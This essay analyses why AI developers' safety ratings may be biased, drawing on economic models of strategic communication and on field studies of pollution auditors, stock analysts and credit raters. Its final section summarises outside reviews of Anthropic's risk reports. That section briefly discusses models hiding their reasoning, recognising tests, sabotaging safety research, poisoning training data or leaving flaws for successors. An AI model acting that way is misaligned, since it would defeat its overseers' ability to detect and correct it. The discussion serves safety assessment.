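Broad words can still be informative, but the boundary between them won't stay in the middle. Suppose "low" first means anything below 0.5 and "high" anything above. The reader's best estimates are then the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose also that the evaluator wants her estimate to be 0.1 below the true risk. If it finds a risk of 0.55, it wants her to think 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it says "low". It does the same for every risk up to 0.6. Readers notice that "low" now covers risks up to 0.6 and raise their estimates to 0.3 and 0.8. The evaluator then says "low" for risks up to 0.65, and after the next adjustment up to 0.675. Each adjustment moves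 the boundary half the remaining distance to 0.7, where it settles.

The algebra gives the same answer directly. Call the boundary c and the bias b. The reader estimates c/2 on hearing "low" and (1 + c)/2 on hearing "high". At the boundary the evaluator must be indifferent between the two words, so the estimate it wants, c − b, has to lie halfway between them:

c − b = (1 + 2c) / 4

c = 1/2 + 2b

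With a bias of 0.1, "low" covers 0 to 0.7 and "high" covers 0.7 to 1, so the reader estimates 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

When the bias is 0.25, the boundary reaches 1, so "low" covers the whole scale. At that bias or above, the evaluator's words give the reader no information, and her estimate stays at 0.5.

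An evaluator with a smaller bias can use more words. In Dean's solution, each interval is narrower than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.05, "low" runs to 0.53, "medium" to 0.87 and "high" to 1. With a bias of 0.01, the evaluator can use seven words, as many as American intelligence analysts have. But the most reassuring word covers 0 to 0.26, while the most alarming covers only 0.98 to 1. An evaluator who wants to reassure will always be vaguest at the reassuring end, where a reader of safety reports most needs precision.

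The evaluator gains little by calling more risks "low". The reader hears "low" 70% of the time and "high" 30% of the time, so her average estimate is 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.5, the same as without a report. She also keeps most of the benefit of having two words. Her average squared error is 0.083 with no words, 0.031 with the boundary at 0.7, and 0.021 with an honest boundary at 0.5. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the evaluator learned the risk.

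The 0.7 boundary is the best that two parties with this conflict can do, but nothing guarantees that they will reach it. There is always another equilibrium in which readers ignore every word, so the evaluator has no reason to choose words with care and readers are right to ignore them.

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show in *Noisy talk* that a small amount of random error in transmission can leave both sides better off for almost every level of bias. This doesn't establish that vague wording helps in safety reports. They credit the idea to the economist Roger Myerson, who imagined a message carried by a pigeon that arrives only half the time. If no pigeon comes, the listener can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, so the sender is willing to send it when a reliable messenger would reveal too much. In the paper's main model, errors occur at random, whatever the message, and both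 sides know how often, but misreadings of a safety report vary with the reader and the harm, and nobody has measured how often they happen.

### The choice of test

An evaluator who can't persuade readers with adjectives may do better by choosing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a persuader who must report every result truthfully but can decide what to investigate. In its example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. If the prosecutor's investigation revealed everything, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. Each of these 60 is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts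 them all, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

In the AI version, 20% of models are dangerous, and a business will buy access to a model only if the chance of danger is at most 5%. Without a test it buys nothing. A perfect test would clear 80% of models. The evaluator gains from every sale, so it wants a test that passes all the safe models and as many dangerous ones as the business will put up with. If the test passes a fraction x of dangerous models, the limit is reached when

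0.2x / (0.2x + 0.8) = 0.05

which gives x = 0.21. Out of 1,000 models, the test passes 800 safe ones and 42 dangerous ones, and 42 out of 842 is 5%. "Passed" therefore means exactly a 5% chance of danger. "Failed" means certain danger, because every safe model passes.

The business gains nothing from this arrangement, and the evaluator gets the whole value of the testing. A limit of 5% implies that the business loses 19 times as much from a dangerous model as it gains from a safe one. It gains 800 units from the safe models and loses 42 × 19, or about 800, from the dangerous ones, so it is no better off than if it had refused them all.

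The 5% also reflects the business's standards more than it reflects the models, because the same evaluator would design a better test for a more demanding reader. If the business accepted at most a 1% chance of danger, the evaluator's best test would pass only 4% of dangerous models, and a model that passed would have a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the business accepted 20%, the evaluator would have no reason to test, since the business would buy anyway.

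All of this depends on the evaluator running the test it announced and reporting the result, whatever it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where this is roughly true. American prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused. The major medical journals won't consider a clinical trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling anyone. A tobacco company can limit how precise a study of smoking will be, but may find it costly to suppress the results afterwards.

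AI developers have more freedom than that. Anthropic's policy, for instance, doesn't fix in advance which tests will count. Suppose the evaluator in the example quietly gives each failed model a second, independent try and counts a pass on either. About 38% of dangerous models then get through, and a model reported as "passed" has an 8.6% chance of being dangerous. A business that knew about the second try would stop buying. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when the audience is rational and knows the rules, no other form of communication gives the persuader more than a test the persuader designs and reports honestly. So the second try helps the evaluator only because the business doesn't know about it.

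### Silence

Evaluators can also leave results out. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from a line of work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. That work fits a test result that outsiders could verify once it was public.

Grossman and Milgrom argued that readers should treat silence as the worst possible news. Suppose every developer has a verified risk score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and can choose whether to publish it. If readers assumed that a silent developer had the average score of 0.5, every developer with a lower score would publish. The silent developers would then have scores between 0.5 and 1, so readers would estimate their risk at 0.75. Every developer below 0.75 would then have a reason to publish, which would raise the estimate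 to 0.875. This would continue until only the worst developer stayed silent. By this reasoning, a report that omits the result of an obvious test should worry a reader about as much as a bad result would.

Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 that this often fails because readers may not know whether there was anything to publish. Suppose only half the developers ran the test, and readers can't tell which half. A developer with a bad score can then hide among those with no score. It will stay silent if its score is worse than the estimate readers attach to silence, and that estimate has to be right on average. If scores are spread evenly from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), these two conditions put the estimate at 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Readers therefore treat silence as slightly worse than the average score of 0.5, although the developers hiding a score average 0.79.

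The more confident readers are that a result exists, the more strongly its omission suggests that it is bad. If nine developers in ten had run the test, the estimate would rise to 0.76. A public register of planned tests would therefore make omissions informative even if it didn't require publication, because readers would know which results to expect.

Security concerns have the same kind of effect as the untested developers, because a developer can have a good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker. As long as some omissions have an innocent explanation, readers can't assume that every omission hides a bad result. Someone who learns about the report from a news story is even worse off, because she can't draw conclusions from an omission she doesn't notice.

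### Pressure towards alarm

Conflicts of interest can also make an evaluator exaggerate danger. A reviewer that is liable for dangers it misses, but not for false alarms, has a reason to warn too often. A developer may win credit for caution by treating a model as dangerous when it probably isn't. Warning about what a model could do also advertises how capable it is.

The cheap talk result is reversed if the evaluator wants the risk to seem higher than it is. If it wants the risk seen 0.1 higher, the boundary moves down from 0.5 to 0.3, so "low" covers 0 to 0.3 and "high" covers 0.3 to 1. Its reassurances are therefore more precise than its warnings.

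The table adds an evaluator of this kind to the two earlier ones. This evaluator says "low" for only 40% of safe models and 2% of dangerous ones. The prior is 5% in each row.

| Evaluator | Chance of danger after "low" | Chance of danger after "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0.55% | 49% |
| Gains from reassurance | 3.6% | 61% |
| Gains from alarm | 0.26% | 7.9% |

If a reader doesn't know which evaluator said "low", the probability could be 0.26% or 3.6%, a fourteenfold difference. Hearing "high" from the evaluator that gains from alarm barely changes her estimate, because that evaluator also says "high" about most safe models.

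A developer can face both pressures at once if it wants people to think that its model is extraordinarily capable but unlikely to hurt anyone. It would then have an incentive to overstate the model's ability when it writes "we cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold", and to understate the risk of harm when it writes "the risk is very low". A reader who decides that the company is "biased towards reassurance", and so treats every worrying sentence in its report as an understatement, would correct the statement about ability in the wrong direction.

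### Evaluators with opposed interests

Whether a second opinion helps depends on the second adviser's bias. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) analyzes a decision maker with two advisers who both know the truth, have different biases that everyone knows, and speak publicly one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision maker does no better than by consulting the less biased one alone. Suppose one evaluator wants risks seen 0.1 lower and another wants them seen 0.2 lower. Reading the second evaluator's report as well as the first still leaves the reader with the same two words and the same boundary at 0.7.

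Consulting two advisers who are biased in opposite directions helps, even when neither would reveal anything alone. An adviser who wants the risk to look high has an incentive to expose an understatement, and one who wants it to look low has an incentive to expose an exaggeration. Krishna and Morgan found that, over part of the scale, the two together reveal the truth exactly. This fails when both are extremists, whose biases are so large that the decision maker learns nothing from them, separately or together. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth, which is an argument for letting a developer and its critics answer each other in public instead of each issuing one report.

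The advisers in Krishna and Morgan's model have exactly the same information, but real evaluators don't. If two evaluators who gain from reassurance run separate tests and make independent mistakes, "low" from both lowers the probability to 2.6% from a prior of 5%, compared with 3.6% after one. If one of the two would instead have preferred to say "high", "low" from both lowers it to 0.19%, and nearly all of that fall comes from that evaluator's report.

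*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that when there is more than one question to answer, two or more evaluators can generally be led to reveal everything they know, however large their conflicts of interest. Their interests don't have to be opposed to each other.

A reader can learn from biased advisers by relying on each one only for questions its bias doesn't affect. Suppose she wants to know how capable a model is and how well its safeguards work. The developer wants the safeguards to look good but doesn't care how capable she thinks the model is. A consultant who sells courses on powerful AI wants the model to look capable but doesn't care about safeguards. She can believe the developer about capability and the consultant about safeguards, however much each would exaggerate about the other subject. Real biases are rarely confined to one question.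 But an evaluator that wants both figures raised by the same amount has no reason to distort the difference between them, and a second evaluator with a different mix of motives can supply the rest of what she needs to work out both figures. The method fails if both evaluators want the figures shifted in the same ratio, even if in opposite directions.

It is also demanding, because the reader has to know the direction of each bias precisely enough to work out which combination of answers to trust. Battaglini's result is for scales that extend without limit in every direction, but a probability must lie between 0 and 100%. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) reopened the question for more general cases, so the result may not carry over to risk ratings unchanged.

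### Readers who know neither the bias nor the tests

These models share two strong assumptions. The first is that the reader knows the adviser's bias. In Krishna and Morgan's model, everyone knows every adviser's bias, and the 0.7 boundary depends on the reader knowing that the bias is 0.1. The second is that the reader is rational. Kamenica (2019), reviewing the work on persuasion, describes the audience in that work as decision makers who understand how the information was produced and update on it by Bayes' rule. Few people who read about an AI model in the news fit that description. *The Economics of Advice* (2011), written with retail finance in mind, instead models an adviser who can't be sure how well the investor sees through advice.

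An evaluator's bias lowers the average risk estimate of a reader who takes words at face value, whereas with a rational reader it only makes the evaluator's language less precise. Suppose a trusting reader believes that "low" means below 0.5 and never learns otherwise. An evaluator with a bias of 0.1 will say "low" for risks up to 0.6, and the reader will put all of them at 0.25. Her average estimate falls to 0.45, although the average risk is still 0.5. With a bias of 0.25, which would leave a rational reader with no information, her average falls to 0.375.

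Trusting readers can also make a report more useful to everyone else. According to Blume and colleagues, Kartik and two co-authors found in 2007 that when some readers are credulous, or lying has a downside for the evaluator, the evaluator can exaggerate and still reveal the truth to anyone who knows how to correct for the exaggeration. This result requires a scale with no upper or lower limit. A specialist who knows that a certain company's "very low" risk is what most people call "low" loses no information, but a newspaper reader who takes the phrase at face value underestimates the risk every time.

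Not knowing how many dangerous models the test catches does similar damage. In the example with a 20% prior, "passed" meant a 5% chance of danger because the test caught 79% of dangerous models. A buyer who assumed that it caught 95% would calculate a 1.2% chance, about a quarter of the correct figure.

A reader who knows that bias is possible, but not whether this evaluator is biased, reaches an estimate between the two she would reach if she knew. If she thinks the report is equally likely to come from an impartial evaluator or one who gains from reassuring her, the word "low" reduces her estimate of the danger from 5% to 2.1%. If the evaluator was impartial, that is about four times too high. Honest evaluators are less convincing because dishonest ones exist, and they can't fix this by choosing more soothing words, because a conflicted evaluator would choose the same ones.

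A conflicted evaluator's words can sometimes be believed when they go against the suspected bias. Blume and colleagues describe a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken (2003) in which the listener suspects the adviser of wanting a figure to look high. An adviser without that bias can then convey low values exactly, but not high ones. Readers of a safety report usually suspect the evaluator of being too reassuring, so by the same logic an unbiased evaluator should be able to give precise warnings, but not precise reassurance.

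Concern for reputation could do more to keep an evaluator honest. In a 2004 model by Wojciech Olszewski, also summarised by Blume and colleagues, the adviser wants people to think it is honest, and the listener has some information of her own. If the adviser cares enough about seeming honest, it tells the whole truth. The listener's own information presumably matters because she can check the advice against it. A lay reader who knows only what the evaluator has told her about an AI model can't catch a misleading answer, so the evaluator has little reason to worry about what she will think.

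## Field evidence on paid evaluators in other industries

Readers of an AI safety report can rarely find out whether the evaluator was right. In some other industries, researchers can check evaluators' reports using later measurements of pollution or investment returns. Their studies show how much paid evaluators bias their verdicts in practice and whether readers correct for it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

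The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court set up a scheme in 1996 that required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what came out of the boiler stack and the waste pipe, and sent the readings to the factory and the state regulator.

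Under the scheme's rules, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false readings. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer that auditors often skipped some measurements.

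Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and changed the rules for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool, instead of the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. (The median gap was 10 days.)
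- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers re-measured a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants as between three quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7% as above it. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit. These differences suggest that the cluster in the auditors' reports came from fraud. Honest readings could also cluster just under a limit, if factories cleaned up only as much as they had to or the regulator set the limit where most factories already were,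 but the back-checks would then have shown the same cluster.

These auditors reported figures in milligrams, but readers could learn only that the plant had passed from most of them. A numerical report therefore does not protect against a conflicted evaluator.

We can also use the experiment to make a rough estimate, across all the pollutants, of how strongly a pass indicated compliance. In the table, we assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a breach.

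| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings really over the limit | 44% | 38% |
| Share of those that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a pass hid a breach | 34% | 8% |

Under the old rules, learning that a plant had passed its audit lowered the probability of a breach only from 44% to 34%. For particles in smoke, the probability fell only from 59% to 56%. The regulator seems to have understood how little a pass showed, since it considered the audits useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

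The new rules cut false passes by 81%, from about 29% of all readings to about 5%, but did not end the misreporting. Auditors still reported that 39% of plants were in the band just under the particle limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. Readers would therefore have learned more about how far to trust a report from who had hired the firm and whether anyone would check its work than from the firm's name.

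About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

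About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues think that the non-filers under the old rules included especially dirty plants. Theory predicts this pattern when outsiders can't tell a good reason for a missing report from a bad one.

In the Gujarat experiment, a second engineer could back-check an audit by measuring the same chimney ten days later. A catastrophe offers no such measurement to repeat, but outsiders could rerun a random fifth of a developer's tests, and its evaluators' pay could depend on how closely the results matched. This would expose invented results and results chosen from several runs, but it wouldn't reveal that a dangerous model can pass a correctly run test, because the rerun would produce the same result. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to get honest test results, but little evidence about whether the tests detect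 danger.

### Stock analysts and small investors

Gujarat's regulator was experienced and had stopped believing what it read. Ordinary investors reading stock recommendations are more like the public reading about AI. Analysts at brokerage firms rate shares from "strong buy" to "strong sell", and they have reasons to be generous. A "buy" rating can bring in orders from anyone, while a "sell" rating mostly concerns people who already own the share. Companies may also stop talking to an analyst who criticises them. "Affiliated" analysts face more pressure because their employer has recently helped the company sell shares and hopes to do so again.

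*Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) covers 121,130 analyst recommendations from 1993 to 2002. Only 4.6% of them were "sell" or "strong sell", and only 2.3% of those from affiliated analysts, so a "hold" was close to the worst rating an analyst would give.

To see who allowed for this, Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked at New York Stock Exchange trades on the day of a recommendation and the day after. They treated trades below $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades above $50,000 as coming from institutions such as pension funds. For each group, they measured whether buying or selling pressure was higher than usual for that share. The main analysis covers 86,962 recommendations between February 1994 and July 2001.

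| Analyst's word | Large traders, unaffiliated analyst | Large traders, affiliated analyst | Small traders, either analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | bought | did not buy | bought |
| Buy | no clear reaction | did not buy | bought |
| Hold | sold | sold | no clear reaction |

Large traders in effect read each recommendation as one step lower, and discounted positive recommendations further when the analyst was affiliated. Small traders followed the recommendations literally, whether or not the analyst was affiliated. The published version, *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (2007), also finds that large traders adjusted downward. The blog Overcoming Bias turned the result into a translation guide for small investors, in which an unaffiliated analyst's "buy" means hold and an affiliated analyst's "buy" means sell. This word scale corrects for the writer's incentives, which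 none of the official probability scales does.

A portfolio that took analysts' recommendations literally, buying on every "buy" or "strong buy" and selling on every "sell" or "strong sell", did worse over a year than the market's movements predicted. It fell short by 4.5% when following unaffiliated analysts and by 17.8% when following affiliated ones. Most of that gap probably reflects the companies rather than the advice, because affiliated analysts cover firms that have recently issued shares. Among such firms only, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5%, following unaffiliated ones returned 13.8%, and buying every newly issued share without advice returned 15.8%.

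Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated. That could explain why they treated both kinds alike, but not why they took "hold" at face value, since anyone who follows recommendations can notice that analysts almost never say "sell". Trade size is an imperfect sign of who made the trade, and recommendations explain only about 1% of the variation in these trades. But *When Security Analysts Talk, Who Listens?* (2007) reports a similar pattern. Small traders reacted to analysts' reports, but large traders appeared to trade more on the information in them, such as the size of the change in a recommendation or an earnings forecast.

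Stock analysts who issue recommendations such as "buy" often publish earnings forecasts as well. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, propose comparing the two to separate analysts who are sincerely too optimistic from those who distort on purpose. A sincere optimist should be too optimistic in both. An analyst who wants small investors to buy has more reason to inflate the recommendation, because small investors follow it. The same comparison could work for a safety report that included both an adjective for the overall risk and a forecast for some countable type of incident over the next six months. If an evaluator's adjectives were consistently more reassuring than its forecasts, there would be some reason to suspect deliberate distortion.

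The study is fairly strong evidence that many lay readers take analysts' ratings literally, even with their own money at stake and years of ratings showing that analysts rarely say "sell". Readers of AI reports have less reason to be careful and much less evidence to learn from. The right correction is harder to determine. All of Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk from October 2025 to August 2026 were "very low" or "low", which resembles the shortage of "sell" ratings, but the ratings would look the same if the models were all safe. For shares, later returns showed that the ratings were too favourable. No later figure will show whether "very low" should have been "low", so the one-step correction can't be applied to AI.

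### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade debt with letters, from AAA downwards, and publish how often debt with each letter has defaulted, so anyone can look up the past default rate for a given letter.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies used the same letter ratings for structured debt, including collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds sold to investors in slices that absorb losses in a fixed order. The seller chose and paid the agency. During the crisis, the agencies downgraded many CDOs they had recently rated highly, and investors who had trusted the ratings lost heavily.

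The published default rates could mislead even if they were accurate. They were based on earlier debt, much of it issued by ordinary companies, and applied to a CDO only if the agency was equally strict in rating it. Suppose, with invented figures, that sound debt defaults 0.1% of the time and weak debt 5%. If 2% of the debt with a certain letter rating is weak, the default rate for that rating is 0.2%. If competition for sellers' business raises the weak share to 30%, the default rate rises to 1.6%. The published table still shows 0.2% until the new debt has had time to default.

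Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies from 2011 that bear on the rating agencies' incentives. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single agency. The team that monitored existing CDO ratings judged them more accurately than the team that issued ratings, which was closer to the business side, and differences between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The second study concerned company debt, and neither study shows how much of the rating failure came from conflicts of interest. The agencies could also have made honest mistakes about a new product, such as underestimating how many loans would default together.

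A probability range printed beside "very low" would also depend on how strictly the developer applied the label. AI also has no record like the thousands of past defaults behind a credit rating table. Suppose an evaluator gives each of 50 models a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe during a year of use, independently of the others. The chance of a year with no catastrophe is 95% if that figure is right, and still 61% if the true figure is 1%. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator isn't understating the risk tenfold.

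Griffin and Tang's comparison of teams is more useful here because it doesn't require waiting for a disaster. If the staff who monitor a model after release rate its risk higher than the staff who approved the release did, the difference is informative even before anyone can say which group is right.

### Telling readers about the conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, however much the policies otherwise differ. Disclosure is easy, and it leaves readers to decide how much to adjust for the conflict.

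In experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally discounted biased advice too little, even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice worse. Advisers who had disclosed a conflict felt freer to exaggerate, as if the warning had met their obligation to the listener. They also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, because they expected the listener to discount their advice.

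Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can leave the listener worse off, as an invented example shows. A jar holds $20 in coins, and the adviser earns more if the listener guesses high. If she doesn't know this, he says $24, and she subtracts $1 out of ordinary caution and guesses $23. When the conflict is disclosed, she subtracts $3, but he now says $28, so she guesses $25 and is off by $5 instead of $3.

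Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, followed this up with studies of the advisers' two motives, moral licence and strategic exaggeration. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that some experiments find the bad effects of disclosure weaker when advisers face feedback, sanctions or professional norms. They are sceptical of the encouraging results, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, their main concern, a conflicted adviser may sincerely believe the advice.

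The same is probably true of many people who write safety reports. A company's staff can sincerely believe their model is safe and also benefit if others agree, so a reader looking for signs of lying will find none.

Competition for clients may reduce biased advice more than disclosing conflicts of interest does. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers with reputations to protect tell clients what jars of coins were worth. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. This depends on clients finding out what was in the jar, and readers of a report on catastrophic risk have no equivalent check. When a developer reports on its own model, disclosure adds almost nothing because the conflict is already obvious. Readers could learn more from disclosure by an outside reviewer, whose funding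 and access they can't otherwise see.

### Which remedies anyone has tried

| Remedy | How far it has been tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay and back-checks, with an accuracy bonus in year two | Field experiment with 473 plants | 81% fewer false passes |
| Accuracy bonus alone | Comparison over time within that experiment | Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began |
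| Disclosing the conflict | Laboratory experiments | Mixed, with some advice becoming more biased |
| Upfront payment for credit ratings | Agreed in 2008 between New York's attorney general and the agencies, not as an experiment | Seller still chose the agency |
| Compulsory rotation of company auditors | Proposed by three former heads of the American securities regulator, not adopted | None |
| Removing the conflict altogether | Proposed | None |

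Only the first of these has good evidence behind it, and that evidence is for several changes made together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If the central pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient. Without back-checks, auditors would probably have taken the higher pay without reporting more accurately. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped by itself, since reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that winter could have contributed.

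The rotation proposal looks weak because Gujarat's old rules made factories change audit firms after three years, and auditors still passed most of the readings that were over the limit. A firm that has to leave one client needs another to hire it, and a reputation for leniency helps.

Don Moore, one of the disclosure researchers, argues in Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* for eliminating conflicts instead of just disclosing them. Gujarat's new rules partly removed the conflict, but they needed a regulator with the power to impose an auditor on a factory. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. They estimated the cost of their reform at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge the reform, because the engineers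 who did the back-checks could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

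## What outside reviewers found in AI companies' assurances

Outside reviewers can read a developer's evidence and judge whether it supports the developer's assurances. They can then report whether they agree with the rating and whether they agree with the argument for it. They cannot remeasure a catastrophe the way Gujarat's engineers remeasured chimney smoke.

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the public evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argued that the companies usually don't explain why their test results, which often look strong, mean that a model is safe. He wrote that they also seldom say what results would have changed their minds.

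Without that information, a reader can't tell how much they can learn from the verdict. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of laboratory knowledge and its developer calls it safe. The verdict is informative if the developer would have called the model dangerous at 65%. But if the developer would have found a reason to call it safe even at 90%, dangerous and safe models get the same verdict, and the reader learns nothing from it. Stein-Perlman's criticism is therefore a reason to ignore an assurance, but not evidence that the model is dangerous.

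METR has gone further, because Anthropic has let it see unpublished material. METR's list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026, and one review for OpenAI, of the methods behind a set of tests. Most of what follows is therefore about Anthropic, but the faults METR found don't show that Anthropic's assurances are worse than its competitors'.

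### Agreement with the rating and with the argument

In October 2025, METR graded the pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 claim by claim. It agreed that the risk from the model was very low and that each of the report's nine pathways to harm contributed little to it. But it only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims supporting those conclusions: that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

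METR raised three significant issues, two of them about detection. Anthropic had argued that a model with a bad motive would have to hide it without writing any of its planning down, which seemed beyond Opus 4. METR replied that the model might not need to plan, because training could make concealment a habit, and that recognising tests could become a habit in the same way. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR thought existing models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if the company took no precautions.

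METR still agreed with the rating, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern. That support weakens as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has undetected harmful aims, and a 2% chance that a model with such aims could cause a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.1%. If the detection argument is weaker than it looks and the chance of undetected harmful aims is really 10%, the risk is still only 0.2%. But for a successor with a 40% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the same correction raises the risk from 2% to 4%.

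METR's wording was no more exact than Anthropic's. METR called the risk "low" in its review's summary and "very low" in the body.

METR's March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report was more critical of the argument. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected it had missed more.

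METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. The lack of incidents is weaker evidence than the lack of demonstrations. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of causing a visible incident in those weeks, seeing none multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by only 0.9. The chance would be even lower for a model that was waiting for a better moment or leaving flaws for a successor to use. Ability is easier to observe, because customers tend to show off what a new model can do. If 80% of models able to carry out serious sabotage would have revealed that ability by then, seeing no sign of it multiplies the odds that the model has it by 0.2. So METR's agreement again seems to have depended on what the model couldn't do.

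In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low" but rejected its argument, which relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's framing, small sample and coarse answer options, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

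METR agreed with the rating because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. It "would likely disagree" if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

When a reader rejects a company's argument but accepts new evidence, she should replace the argument with the evidence, not combine the two. Suppose she starts with a 4% probability that the model is unsafe, or odds of 1:24, and the company's report halves the odds to 1:48, or about 2%. METR then persuades her that the report is worth nothing, but that the results of later tests are ten times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. She should go back to 1:24 and multiply by 0.1, which gives 1:240, or 0.4%. This is well below the 2% she held after reading the report, even though she now gives the report no weight. Multiplying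 1:48 by 0.1 would give 0.2%, which is too low because it still counts the argument she rejected.

In March and May, METR published two versions of each review, one covering Anthropic's original report and one covering the revised report, and recommended the first to readers. A reviewer's comments improve a report, so the final text can make the developer's unaided reasoning look better than it was. During the October 2025 review, the count fell from 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 minor and 3 significant, even though METR added some new issues to its list. An assessment without outside review probably contains more errors of this kind than a reviewed one.

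The first review of the August 2026 report came out on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

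Reviewers who see only the developer's report can catch bad reasoning but not incidents the developer failed to record, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the model is safe. If such reviewers would agree with the rating for 95% of safe models and 85% of dangerous ones, a reader who thought the model had a 2% chance of being dangerous should lower that to about 1.8%.

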